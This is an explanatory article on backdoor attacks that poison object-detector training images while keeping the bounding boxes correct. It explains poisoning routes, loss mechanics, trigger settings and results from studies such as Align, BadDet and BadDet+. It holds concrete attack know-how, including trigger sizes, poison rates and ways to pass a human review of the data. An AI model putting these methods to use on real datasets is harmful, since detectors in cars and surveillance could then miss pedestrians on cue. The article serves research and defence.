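# Clean-Annotation Backdoors in Object Detectors: Poisoned Training Images with Correct Bounding Boxes

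## What is a backdoor in an object detector, and when are its training boxes correct?

An object detector is a program that locates the objects in a picture and names the class of each one. Cars use detectors to spot pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to follow people. Developers build a detector by training a neural network on thousands of pictures in which someone has drawn a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and labeled its class. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants during this training. The detector works normally until a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, comes into view. It then makes the error the attacker wanted, such as missing a pedestrian or reporting one on an empty road.

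One way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data, which researchers call poisoning. Most poisoning attacks on detectors are label-changing attacks, which alter pictures and also remove, add, resize or relabel boxes. A few are clean-annotation attacks, which alter only the pictures and leave every box and class label consistent with what a person sees. Someone who checks the boxes against the pictures finds no mistakes, but the detector still learns a false rule.

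### One street image

Suppose a street image shows a person on the left and a bicycle on the right, and its annotation file has one entry for each. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), an early and much-cited study of backdoors in detectors, represents each entry as a class plus the coordinates of two opposite corners of the box. For example, the person's box might run from (200, 120) to (280, 360) and the bicycle's from (340, 220) to (500, 360), in pixels. Everything outside the two boxes is background. It has no entry in the file, and training treats it as containing no object.

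A trained detector returns a similar list with confidence scores added. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) represents each prediction as a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users normally discard predictions with low scores. Many detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates how likely a region is to contain an object of any class. Others use only class scores and treat a region as background if all of them are low.

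Testers judge whether a predicted box is in the right place by its intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The person's box above is 80 pixels wide and 240 tall, so it covers 19,200 square pixels. If the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes overlap by 14,400 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.6. That passes the common threshold of 0.5 but fails a stricter one of 0.75.

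The standard accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, testers sort the predictions by confidence and go down the list, tracking what share of the predictions so far are right (precision) and what share of the real objects the detector has found (recall). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same IoU threshold. For example, the unpoisoned detector that Liu and colleagues used for comparison scored 72.2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 57.0 at 0.75. An attacker wants mAP on clean images to stay close to normal because the detector's owner will check it.

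### What the attacker wants, and how to count it

*ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, distinguishes three kinds of malicious behavior. In object disappearance, the person in the street image carries the trigger and the detector returns no box for them. In object generation, the trigger lies on bare road and the detector reports an object there. In misclassification, the bicycle carries the trigger and the detector returns a well-placed box with the wrong class, such as "person".

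Attacks are measured by their poison rate and attack success rate. The poison rate is the fraction of training images that are altered, though some studies count objects or triggers instead. COCO, the benchmark that most of this work uses, has about 118,000 training images, so a poison rate of 5% means roughly 5,900 altered images. The attack success rate is the share of triggers shown at test time that produce the result the attacker intended.

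The second number can be misleading. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2026) points out that tests of misclassification usually count a success as soon as the detector reports the attacker's class for the triggered object. But a detector can return several boxes for one object, so the attack may count as a success even if the detector labels the bicycle "person" in one box and "bicycle" in another. Some studies of disappearance instead report how far mAP drops on images full of triggers. *BadDet+* criticizes this measure too, because duplicate or badly placed boxes can lower mAP even when no object has disappeared.

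### Attacks that change the boxes

Chan and colleagues defined four attacks, two of which cause misclassification. In the regional version, each trigger changes the predicted class of the object it sits on, while in the global version a single trigger in the corner of the image changes the predicted class of every object. All four attacks edit the annotation file to train the detector directly on wrong answers.

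Luo and colleagues, in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), aimed to make objects of any class vanish from the detector's output, whereas the disappearance attack in *BadDet* targets one chosen class. They put a white patch at the center of each randomly selected object, covering 1% of its box area, and set the box's width and height to zero. The object's class and center point stay in the annotation file.

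Here is what each attack does to the street image if the attacker's chosen class is "person":

| Attack | Where the trigger goes | Annotation afterwards | What a checker could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (Chan and colleagues) | A random spot, say on the road | Person, bicycle, and a new "person" box around the trigger | A box with nobody in it |
| Regional misclassification (Chan and colleagues) | Top-left corner of the bicycle's box | Both boxes in place, both labeled "person" | A bicycle labeled "person" |
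| Global misclassification (Chan and colleagues) | Top-left corner of the image | Both boxes in place, both labeled "person" | A bicycle labeled "person" |
| Disappearance (Chan and colleagues) | Top-left corner of the person's box | Bicycle only | A person without a box |
| Zero-size box (Luo and colleagues) | Center of a random object, say the person | Bicycle, plus a "person" entry with zero width and height | A person without a visible box |

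Dunnett and colleagues inspected detectors trained with zero-size boxes and often found duplicate detections and stray boxes near the triggered objects. They think the zero dimensions are the likely cause. For comparison, they also tested a variant that deletes the boxes instead.

Researchers still publish label-changing attacks. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) targets detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The attacker inserts a burst of artificial events into the background next to real objects, keeps all the true boxes, and adds fake ones. The trained detector then produces many spurious candidates whenever the burst appears. In the street image, the person and the bicycle would keep their boxes, and the attacker would add many boxes that contain no object beside them.

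In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) consider *BadDet* easy for a person checking the data to catch, because the number of objects in the file no longer matches the number in the picture. That is true of the generation and disappearance attacks. In the misclassification attacks, the count is right but the class is wrong, which is almost as obvious when the object is a bicycle. Luo and colleagues disagree, at least about missing boxes. They argue that annotators often skip objects, especially in crowded scenes, so one more unboxed person looks like ordinary carelessness, but they did not test this on human checkers.

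A missing box in a single image can pass for an honest omission, but the poisoning is easier to notice across a dataset. At the 5% poison rate Luo and colleagues used, a person checking 200 random images should find about ten poisoned ones, each with the same white patch in the middle of the unboxed object. Honest omissions don't follow that pattern. Zero-size boxes are even easier to detect, since a short script that looks for boxes without area would find every one.

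### Three meanings of "clean"

The term "clean" comes from image classification, where each picture has a single label. In a clean-label attack on a classifier, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the class the trigger is meant to produce, so the labels stay correct. A detector's label is a list of boxes, and leaving a box out also affects what the network learns. For detectors, "clean" can therefore mean at least three things, and an attack may meet one definition but not another.

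In the loosest sense, training boxes are correct if nobody has changed the annotation file. But if an attacker pastes a second person into the street image, the unchanged file becomes wrong because it lists only one person. Cheng and colleagues' definition excludes this case by requiring both that annotation files are unchanged and that the number of objects visible in an image matches the number listed for it.

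This extra condition leads to a second meaning of "correct", in which the boxes match the picture that a person inspects. This is the meaning that matters for auditing a dataset, because it determines whether comparing the boxes with the pictures can reveal poisoning.

A third meaning is that the boxes match the picture the network trains on. That picture often differs slightly from the one people check, because they usually check large photographs before software shrinks them to the detector's input size. *TransCAB* (2022) exploits this difference with an image much like the running example. The inspector sees a large photograph with one person and one bicycle, both correctly boxed. The shrunken version also shows a second person, who wears a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it and has no box.

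The attack of Cheng and colleagues, which later papers call Align, meets all three conditions. It pastes triggers into the background or onto objects that already have correct boxes, and the boxes remain correct at any image size. The attack in *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) also meets all three if the conditions are applied to laser scans instead of pictures. It adds a cluster of points to scanned cars and leaves the cars' boxes and labels unchanged. *TransCAB* clearly meets the second condition and fails the third. The first hardly applies to it, because the attacker supplies the annotations along with the images and writes them to fit the large photograph. The attacks in *BadDet*, the zero-size attack and *Event Burst Trigger* meet none of the three.

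None of these meanings requires the images to look unaltered. At full strength, Align's triggers are plainly visible patches. A careful checker would find no wrong box but might wonder why the same small pattern keeps appearing. Cheng and colleagues suggest blending the trigger into the image to make it less conspicuous.

### The reverse case: false labels on untouched images

Clean-image backdoors are the reverse of clean-annotation backdoors, though the similar names cause confusion. The attacker can falsify labels but cannot alter the images, so the trigger must be something the images already contain.

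*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses a combination of classes as the trigger. In one of its attacks on COCO, the trigger is a person, a car and a traffic light appearing in the same image, and the attacker removes "traffic light" from the labels of training images that show all three. With 1.5% of the training set mislabeled this way, the trained models missed the traffic light in about 90% or more of the test images with all three. These models were multi-label classifiers, which list the classes in an image but draw no boxes. Chen and colleagues expect the method to work on detectors too but left the full evaluation for later work.

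*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) applies the idea to ordinary classifiers with one label per image. In its example, if every photograph taken on a cloudy day has the attacker's label, the network may learn to give that label whenever the sky is gray. The paper's actual trigger is a weighted sum of the pixels in one corner of the image. The attacker picks a cutoff so that exactly the desired share of training images lies above it, then falsifies the labels of those images. At test time, a slight change to that corner pushes any image over the cutoff.

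*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on detectors in which the trigger is the overlap of two real objects, so the attacker doesn't need to paste a pattern into the image. In one example, a person stands in front of a sheep, and the attacker gives the sheep a second, slightly shifted box labeled "dog". But the supplement describes an extra term in the training objective that forces the scores of the classes involved into a fixed order, so false labels alone are not enough and the attacker must also control the training.

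All of these attacks leave false labels in the dataset. A careful review of the annotations could in principle find these labels, but it would not detect a clean-annotation attack.

### How poisoned images get in

*TransCAB* lists four routes into a training set, and they give the attacker different powers.

Web scraping is the most natural fit for a clean-annotation attack. The pictures in ImageNet, a very large dataset, came from the internet, and crowd workers annotated them afterwards. An attacker can post altered pictures online and wait for someone to collect them. The annotators then draw correct boxes around what they see, without any help from the attacker. A label-changing attack cannot work this way, because whoever posts the pictures never handles the annotation file. However, the attacker cannot control how many of the pictures end up in the dataset, and so cannot control the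 poison rate.

Outsourcing gives an attacker more control, because a contractor who delivers both images and boxes can falsify either. *TransCAB* cites the FLIC dataset, which was annotated through Amazon's crowdsourcing service Mechanical Turk. Its makers then checked the results by hand and rejected some images, for example those in which something hid the person. Such a review gives a dishonest contractor a reason to keep the boxes correct. Volunteers who contribute to a shared collection are in a similar position, as is an insider who adds images to the training set and does not want colleagues to notice.

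Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can more realistically reach the scenes or the labels. Parsons and Li think it is the scenes. They argue that crowdsourced labels pass through review stages meant to catch inconsistencies, and that companies that record and annotate their own driving data keep tight control of the labeling. Chen and colleagues assume a company that takes its own photographs and sends them out for labeling, so a dishonest worker can reach only the labels. Both arrangements exist, so which attack a developer should worry about depends on which part of the work is outsourced.

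Liu et al. and Dunnett et al. instead assume that the attacker trains the detector and hands over the finished model. This attacker has little reason to keep the boxes correct, because the victim may never see the training data.

Parsons and Li also describe an attack that needs no access to the dataset. The attacker fixes a small, inconspicuous object to cars on streets where data-collection vehicles drive, and the vehicles record the trigger. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Parsons and Li added their points to existing public scans by computer, and they leave open whether a physical object would have the same effect.

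## Why can a detector learn a backdoor when no label is wrong?

During training, a detector makes predictions across the whole image, and in the background the correct answer is "no object". If an attacker pastes a small patterned square onto the bare road in the street image, the detector learns to predict "no object" for regions containing the square. That answer is correct for this image, but nobody wrote it down as a label, so a checker has no entry to compare with the picture.

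In their disappearance attack, Cheng and colleagues scatter triggers over the unlabeled background of training images. They expect the network to treat the trigger as a sign of background, even when it later appears on a person. Their generation attack instead puts the trigger at the center of correctly boxed objects of one class, so that the network associates the trigger with that class label.

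### How background enters the loss

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. Each family of detectors counts background in the loss differently.

YOLO detectors make all their predictions in a single pass. For the original version, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and had each cell predict two boxes, 98 in total. The cell that contains an object's center is responsible for detecting that object. Each predicted box has a confidence score C, and two terms of the loss compare it with a target Ĉ:

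- Object term: Σ (C − Ĉ)² over the boxes responsible for an object, where Ĉ is the IoU of the predicted and true boxes.
- No-object term: 0.5 × Σ (C − Ĉ)² over the boxes not responsible for any object, where Ĉ = 0.

In the street image, the centers of the person and the bicycle fall in different cells. The other 47 cells are empty, so their 94 boxes have a target of zero. Redmon and colleagues found that empty cells often outweighed the cells with objects and could destabilize training, so they gave the no-object term a weight of only 0.5.

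Cheng and colleagues explain their attack with these squared terms, but YOLOv3, one of the detectors they tested, has a different loss. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) trains a separate objectness score by logistic regression. If a box with no object has objectness score p, its loss is −log(1 − p). Training ignores a box that overlaps a true box by more than 0.5 but isn't its best match. Boxes that are neither ignored nor a best match are trained only to predict "no object", as *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) explains.

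Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first is a region proposal network, which picks out regions that might contain an object of any class. According to *Faster R-CNN* (2015), it starts from reference boxes called anchors, in nine combinations of size and shape at each location, or about 20,000 for an image of 1000 × 600 pixels. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7 or is the highest for that box. It counts as background if its IoU is below 0.3 with every true box, and training skips the anchors in between. The loss is:

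L = (1/N_cls) Σ L_cls(pᵢ, pᵢ*) + λ (1/N_reg) Σ pᵢ* L_reg(tᵢ, tᵢ*)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that anchor i is an object, and pᵢ* is 1 for an object and 0 for background. The first sum is the log loss on that probability. The second measures errors in the box's position tᵢ and is zero when pᵢ* is 0. N_cls, N_reg and λ only balance the two sums. A background anchor therefore only trains the network to lower its object score at that anchor.

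In this loss, "background" means that no object of the anchor's size and shape is there. Suppose the network receives the street image at its original size. A square anchor 256 pixels wide and centered on the person contains the person's whole box, but the IoU is 19,200 / 65,536, or 0.29, so the anchor is a background example even though a person is at its center.

Each training step uses only 256 anchors per image, and at most half of them can be objects. In an image with few objects, nearly all 256 are background. In the larger of the paper's two networks, each prediction depends on an area about 228 pixels across. A single trigger in a 1000 × 600 image therefore falls within that area for roughly 9% of the locations, so it would influence around twenty of the sampled anchors.

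The second stage of Faster R-CNN sorts the proposed regions into K object classes plus one background class, as *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) describes. An unboxed trigger can therefore receive the label "background" a second time. A disappearance attack may not need this second label, because if the first stage doesn't propose the region around a person, the second stage never classifies it.

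DETR, described in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), has no grid or anchors. It has a fixed number of output slots, far more than the seven objects in an average COCO image. During training, a matching procedure pairs each true box with one slot, and every remaining slot has the target class "no object". The loss for each remaining slot is −log p(no object), divided by ten because there are so many of these slots. Slots are not tied to fixed parts of the image, so a trigger on the road has no "no object" label of its own. The training signal is therefore less direct, and the network learns only that none of its slots should report a box there.

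### Does YOLOv8 have an objectness score?

YOLOv8 has no confidence score, although Cheng and colleagues, who also attacked that model, describe the score as something all YOLO models share. The code reference from Ultralytics, YOLOv8's developer, splits the output of the detection layers into only box values and class scores. In a copy of the training code on Hugging Face, the loss has one part for classes, two for boxes, and none for objectness. The box parts apply only where the program has assigned an object, while the class part also covers background.

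The same explanation applies to YOLOv8, with class scores in place of the objectness score. YOLOv8 marks a region as background through low class scores alone, so on COCO the target for an unboxed region is zero for each of the 80 classes. The model can learn to associate a trigger there with low class scores. This is somewhat harder to learn because the trigger has to lower whichever class score the object would have raised, whereas in YOLOv3 lowering the objectness score hides an object of any class.

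Cheng and colleagues plotted heat maps of the networks' scores for some example images. A trigger on an object lowered the objectness score in the poisoned YOLOv3 and the corresponding score in Faster R-CNN's proposal network. They published no such maps for YOLOv8 or DETR.

### Correct labels permit the backdoor but do not force it

Neither attack ever shows the network the situation in which the backdoor is supposed to work:

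| Region | Disappearance attack | Generation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object without trigger | In training, as an object | In training, except for target-class objects if the attacker puts triggers on all of them |
| Background without trigger | In training, as "no object" | In training, as "no object" |
| Background with trigger | In training, as "no object" | Never in training; the attacker wants a detection |
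| Object with trigger | Never in training; the attacker wants "no object" | In training, as an object of the target class |

A label-changing attack fills in the missing case with a false label. For example, it shows the network a person with a trigger and no box, so the network can fit its training data only by learning the backdoor. A clean-annotation attack leaves that case out of the training data. In the disappearance attack, a detector that ignores the trigger can fit every label, and so can one that reports nothing when the trigger is present. Which of these the network learns depends on how it generalizes, so results can vary widely between detectors and setups. Dunnett and colleagues got much lower success rates than Cheng and colleagues when they retested the disappearance attack.

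### A simple additive model

An example with invented numbers shows what has to happen for the backdoor to form. Suppose a detector scores each region by adding up the evidence in it, and reports an object if the total is above zero. A typical object scores +4 and empty background scores −4, which correspond to a 98% and a 2% probability of an object on the usual logistic scale. The trigger adds a fixed amount t wherever it appears.

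A triggered object scores 4 + t, so it disappears only if t is below −4. The same t applies to triggered background in the training images, which scores −4 + t. The trigger can therefore hide an object only if it also lowers the score of empty background below −8.

The labels don't require the network to learn the trigger. At a score of −4, the network already classifies the background correctly, with a log loss of 0.018. Lowering the score to −8 reduces the loss to 0.0003, so learning the trigger improves it very little. A label-changing attack gives the network a much stronger training signal. If a triggered person is labeled "background" while the network still scores them at +4, the loss is 4.02, more than 200 times the loss for background at −4.

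However, the trigger never appears on an object during training, so no example pushes t back up. Many small decreases in t can add up, and whether it ever reaches −4 depends on details such as the number of triggers and the length of training. Dunnett and colleagues argue that detectors make so many background predictions that the poisoned examples contribute only a small part of the total update to the network. They make this argument about disappearance attacks that relabel triggered objects as background, but dilution should matter here too. They also point out that some detectors, including DINO, a descendant of DETR, use focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right, and most triggered background would be among those examples.

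The squared loss that Cheng and colleagues quote would penalize a purely additive trigger. In the original YOLO, the final layer can output any number, and the target for background is zero. Suppose an object has a confidence of 1 and the detector reports everything above 0.5. A trigger that lowers the object's score below 0.5 also lowers the score of empty background below −0.5, which the squared loss penalizes. YOLOv3's logistic loss doesn't penalize this, because lowering the score on background always reduces the loss.

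In a generation attack, background scores −4 and a triggered object of the target class should score +4, so the object's natural features and the trigger must together add 8. The labels don't determine how much each adds. At test time the trigger lies on bare road, which scores −4 + t, where t is the amount the trigger adds, so a false detection requires t to exceed 4. If the network learned the features and the trigger at the same speed, each would add exactly 4 and the score would be 0, right at the threshold. But a trigger that looks the same every time may well be easier to learn than hair dryers photographed from many angles, in which case t would exceed 4. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes backdoors in general as shortcuts of this kind.

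The calculation changes if the training set also contains untriggered objects of the class. Those objects must get from −4 to +4 without the trigger, so the natural features have to supply the whole rise of 8. The trigger is then unnecessary, and t can stay at zero. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by putting a trigger on every object of the target class.

That choice has a drawback in the additive model. If the shares add up to exactly 8 and the trigger supplies more than 4, the natural features supply less than 4, and a real object of the class without a trigger scores below zero. The detector would miss such objects, as well as report false ones where only the trigger appears. Losing one class would barely lower an average over 80 classes.

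### What real networks add

The additive model assumes that the trigger has the same effect everywhere, but real networks are nonlinear, so the effect can depend on what surrounds the trigger. A network might respond to the trigger only on flat surfaces such as road and sky, and then a trigger on a person would do nothing. Or the trigger might block the signals for heads and wheels in an earlier layer, which could make the detector miss a person without pushing empty background near −8. Both behaviors are compatible with correct labels. The heat maps confirm that the score falls when the trigger is on an object, but they cannot show how the network lowers it.

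A trigger also covers part of the object, which can lower the score even without a backdoor. To limit this effect, Cheng and colleagues tested disappearance only on objects at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger, so the trigger never covered more than 4% of the box. The person in the street image, whose box is 80 pixels wide, could therefore carry a trigger at most 16 pixels wide. They also tested the same triggers on unpoisoned detectors, which rarely missed an object because of them.

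The trigger's position also matters. In the original YOLO, the grid cell at an object's center is responsible for detecting the whole object. Cheng and colleagues put the trigger at the center in their disappearance tests, so it falls in the cell whose score it has to lower. A trigger near the edge of a large object could fall in a cell whose target is already zero. It might still have some influence, because each prediction draws on a wide area of the image, but neither Cheng and colleagues nor Dunnett and colleagues tried this attack with off-center triggers.

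Hiding an object can also require lowering more than one score. Faster R-CNN trains several overlapping anchors on the same object, so the object disappears only if none of them leads to a detection. YOLOv3 assigns each object to one box, but during training it ignores close neighbors instead of lowering their scores, so a neighbor may detect the object when the assigned box does not.

### How image classifiers differ

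Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) began with the simplest clean-label attack, which only adds a trigger to some images of the target class. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. The attack mostly failed. Even with triggers on 25% of the target class's images, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. They suggest that the network can already recognize a bird, for example, by its natural features, so learning the trigger helps little in training. The same is true in the additive model when untriggered examples remain.

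Turner and colleagues then altered the poisoned images so that their natural features were less useful to a network, but a person would still agree with the label. With only 75 of these images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes. To check whether the network was relying on the trigger, they measured its loss during training on the poisoned images with the triggers removed. The loss stayed high throughout, so the network was relying on the trigger rather than the images' natural features.

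They also poisoned every image in the target class. The network then misclassified the entire class when the trigger was absent, as the additive model predicts when the trigger accounts for most of the rise in the class's score. Detectors may behave somewhat differently, but the same competition between the trigger and natural features occurs in the generation attack.

The disappearance attack has no direct counterpart in these experiments. Every CIFAR-10 image belongs to one of ten object classes, with no class for background, so an attacker cannot teach the network to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. An attacker can teach a detector this association by placing the trigger in the background, since almost every image has some.

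It is less clear why a network learns such an association so readily. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3, the disappearance attack was effective after one pass through the training data, while the generation attack took slightly longer. They suspect that background is easier to associate with a trigger because much of it is simple texture, such as brick, sky and calm water. But Turner and colleagues' reasoning suggests that simple backgrounds should make a trigger harder to learn, because a network can recognize plain sky as background without one.

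Resemblance to background cannot be the whole explanation. A person's rectangular box also contains some road and wall, yet detectors still learn to find people. The important difference may be that the trigger appears only outside boxes during training, whereas ordinary textures appear both inside and outside them.

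## How do triggers in the background make objects disappear?

To poison a training image for Align's disappearance attack, Cheng and colleagues paste copies of the trigger at random spots in the background. The copies never touch a bounding box or overlap each other. In the street image, they might land on the road, the sky or a shopfront. After training, the attacker puts the trigger on an object, and the detector should no longer detect that object. The attack doesn't target a specific class, so the object can be a person, a bicycle or anything else the detector was trained to detect.

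Cheng and colleagues keep the triggers outside the boxes to protect the detector's accuracy on clean images. As a side effect, the detector probably learns to keep reporting objects that have a trigger nearby, because some poisoned images will show a trigger right next to a real object that still has its box. If so, a sticker on a lamp post would not hide the pedestrian beside it, and the attacker would have to get the trigger onto the pedestrian.

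### The tests on COCO

Cheng and colleagues trained four detectors on COCO's 118,000 training images and tested them on its 5,000 validation images. Their trigger was an opaque patch of random noise, 30 by 30 pixels, and they placed five copies of it in each poisoned image. They poisoned 10% of the images for YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, and every image for Faster R-CNN and DETR.

The tests included several controls for objects that disappear without a backdoor. One required each object to be at least five times as wide and five times as tall as the trigger at its center, so the results describe large objects. With a 30-pixel trigger, an object must be at least 150 by 150 pixels. Neither object in the street image would qualify, because the person's box is only 80 pixels wide and the bicycle's is only 120 pixels tall.

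Cheng and colleagues also counted an object only if, without the trigger, the same poisoned detector had found it with the right class and an IoU above 0.5. The table includes their results for the same triggers on clean detectors. All figures are percentages, and mAP is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Poison rate | Attack success | Success on clean detector | mAP, clean detector | mAP, poisoned detector |
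|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10 | 93.5 | 6.6 | 44.3 | 43.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 10 | 85.9 | 2.5 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 | 77.0 | 2.5 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| DETR | 100 | 50.7 | 1.6 | 39.9 | 39.1 |

The patch succeeded at most 6.6% of the time on clean detectors, so the patch itself explains only a small part of the effect. The poisoned detectors lost at most 0.8 points of mAP, which an owner could easily attribute to chance.

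DETR was the hardest to attack, even though all its training images contained triggers. This fits the less direct training signal in its loss. The different poison rates are unlikely to explain DETR's low attack success rate, because when Cheng and colleagues poisoned every image for YOLOv3 as well, its rate rose to 99.5%, which widened the gap between the two detectors.

### Smaller, fainter and fewer triggers

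Cheng and colleagues then changed one feature of the trigger at a time, poisoning every training image in these runs. The scores match those of YOLOv3.

| Trigger | Attack success (%) | mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 30 × 30 noise, opaque, five per image | 99.5 | 43.5 |
| 10 × 10 pixels | 97.9 | 42.1 |
| Copyright mark instead of noise | 99.4 | 43.6 |
| Melon pattern instead of noise | 96.8 | 42.4 |
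| Blended at 80% | 98.3 | 42.6 |
| Blended at 50% | 98.7 | 42.3 |
| Two per image | 98.8 | 43.0 |
| One per image | 99.3 | 42.7 |

Hardly any of the changes affected the success rate, but it was so close to 100% that an effect would have been hard to see. Even the run with one trigger per image used about 118,000 triggers, twice as many as the YOLOv3 run at a 10% poison rate. Trigger size or transparency might matter a great deal when an attacker can poison only a few thousand images.

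One detector can also hold two backdoors. Cheng and colleagues used the copyright mark to make objects disappear, which succeeded 92.0% of the time, and the noise patch to create false objects, which succeeded 98.7% of the time.

The heat maps in which a trigger lowers an object's score cover only the coarsest of YOLOv3's three output grids, so they do not show whether the finer grids respond the same way. The success rates are better evidence about the finer grids, because a detection from any grid would have kept the object in the output.

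When a COCO-trained detector was run without retraining on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, the disappearance attack succeeded 97.5% of the time and the generation attack 91.2%. The backdoor evidently doesn't depend on the kinds of scenes in COCO. But BDD100K is an existing dataset, so the triggers were still added digitally, and the test didn't cover a printed patch in front of a camera.

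### The retest

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues published a retest of the disappearance attack on COCO. They mainly objected that the original tests used a trigger of the same pixel size in training and testing, regardless of the object's size. A sticker on a real object looks smaller as the object moves away, staying in proportion to it.

Dunnett and colleagues therefore tested the attack both with the trigger at its training size and with the trigger scaled to the object. The scaled trigger's width was 10% of the object's shorter side, with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 24. The person in the street image would carry an 8-pixel trigger and the bicycle a 12-pixel one. They also trained a variant of the attack, Align Random, with background triggers of random sizes. They used the detectors Faster R-CNN, DINO and FCOS, a one-stage detector.

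| Detector | Align, fixed size | Align, scaled | Align Random, scaled | mAP, clean detector | mAP, Align | mAP, Align Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 35.1 |
| FCOS | 56.0 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| DINO | 50.7 | 32.2 | 79.9 | 50.4 | 44.1 | 38.5 |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates in percent. Scaling the trigger to the object cut success by 19 to 24 points. The drop comes from a mismatch between trigger sizes in training and use, not from small size itself, since 10-pixel triggers worked well for Cheng and colleagues when the detector had trained on that size. Training with triggers of random sizes removed the mismatch, and Faster R-CNN and FCOS then did about as badly with scaled triggers as they had with fixed ones.

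Liu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to trigger size in a label-changing attack that makes DETR report every object as a person. They trained with a 50-pixel trigger and then resized it. The success rate was 87% at the original size, around 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. They think this happens because a resized trigger reaches different layers of the network, which work at different resolutions.

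The attack that reached 79.9% on DINO also lowered its mAP from 50.4 to 38.5, a drop that an owner who knows DINO's normal score would notice. This particular attack may not explain the whole drop, because DINO lost between 4 and 12 points under every attack that Dunnett and colleagues tried on COCO. A less accurate detector also misses more objects even without a trigger. Dunnett and colleagues describe no rule that excludes such objects from the count, so ordinary misses may account for part of the 79.9%.

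### Why the two sets of results differ

The size mismatch explains the drop from fixed to scaled triggers, but the fixed-size results were already lower than the original ones. Faster R-CNN is the only detector in both studies, and its success rate was 77.0% in the first and 61.8% in the second. Several other things changed between them:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
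| Detectors | YOLOv3, YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, DETR | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO |
| Trigger pattern | Random noise | Plain blue square |
| Trigger width compared with the object | At most 20% | About 10% in the scaled test |
| Smallest object tested | 150 × 150 pixels with the default trigger | 40 pixels on the shorter side in the scaled test |
| Objects missed without the trigger | Excluded | No stated exclusion |
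| Training | The same optimizer and learning rate for all four | The standard pipeline for each detector |
| Clean mAP of Faster R-CNN | 40.3 | 37.0 |

The choice of detectors matters most for the headline figures. The original attack did best on the two YOLO models, which the COCO retest did not include. The retest did include DINO, a descendant of DETR, and its fixed-size result of 50.7% happens to equal the original result for DETR. The retest therefore doesn't contradict the original 93.5% for YOLOv3, which neither group has tried to reproduce with scaled triggers.

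The blue square is a less likely explanation. Dunnett and colleagues tried four other colored squares with their own attack and got similar or higher success. But their attack trains the detector directly to ignore triggered objects, so it may be less sensitive to a poor trigger than Align is. A plain blue square also resembles things that occur naturally inside boxes, such as a patch of a blue shirt, which would weaken the trigger's association with background.

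The initial weights could matter too. Dunnett and colleagues write that they started from COCO-pretrained weights where these existed. If the Align runs did too, the detector was already good at recognizing background before it was trained on any triggers, so learning the trigger would have reduced its training loss very little. A network that learns triggers and background at the same time can reduce its loss more by using the trigger.

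The counting method probably doesn't explain the lower scores. The retest counts an attack as successful if the detector no longer reports the object's original class in roughly the right place, so a wrong label or a badly placed box also counts. This and the missing exclusion should raise the success rate.

Dunnett and colleagues also have a stake in the comparison because they propose a rival attack, BadDet+. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the detector recognizes a triggered object, and it reached 97% to 98% on the same three detectors. They ran the competing attacks at the poison rates from the original papers, without tuning them for the new test. However, they built Align Random, which gave Align a better chance of success than the original version. The comparison is also uneven because BadDet+ needs control of the training process, whereas Align needs only the images.

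Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that poisoned data alone cannot reliably make objects disappear. With scaled triggers, deleting the boxes of triggered objects hid 35% of them from FCOS and 40% from Faster R-CNN, barely more than Align's 33% and 38%. On DINO, deleting boxes hid 97%, again with a large loss of accuracy. Align, which keeps the boxes correct, therefore hid almost as many objects as deletion did on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but far fewer on DINO.

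### Where the trigger sits

A real attacker cannot always put a sticker in the exact middle of an object or choose where the object appears in the picture. Both positions can affect a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested how the trigger's position in the image affects attacks on DETR. Their attacks change labels and require control of training. One of them hides objects of a chosen class. After training with the trigger always in the top-left corner, this attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the trigger was in that corner, but only 9.7% of the time on average when they moved it across the image in steps of 50 pixels. When they instead trained with a trigger that varied in position, size and viewing angle, the average rose to 99.4%.

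Align scatters its triggers at random, so this weakness should affect it much less. The trigger's position within the object is a bigger concern, because both COCO studies of Align put the trigger at the center. Dunnett and colleagues varied the position for other attacks, using photographs of traffic signs. They left Align out because its fixed number of background triggers would have needed adjusting for the widely varying sizes of the images and signs.

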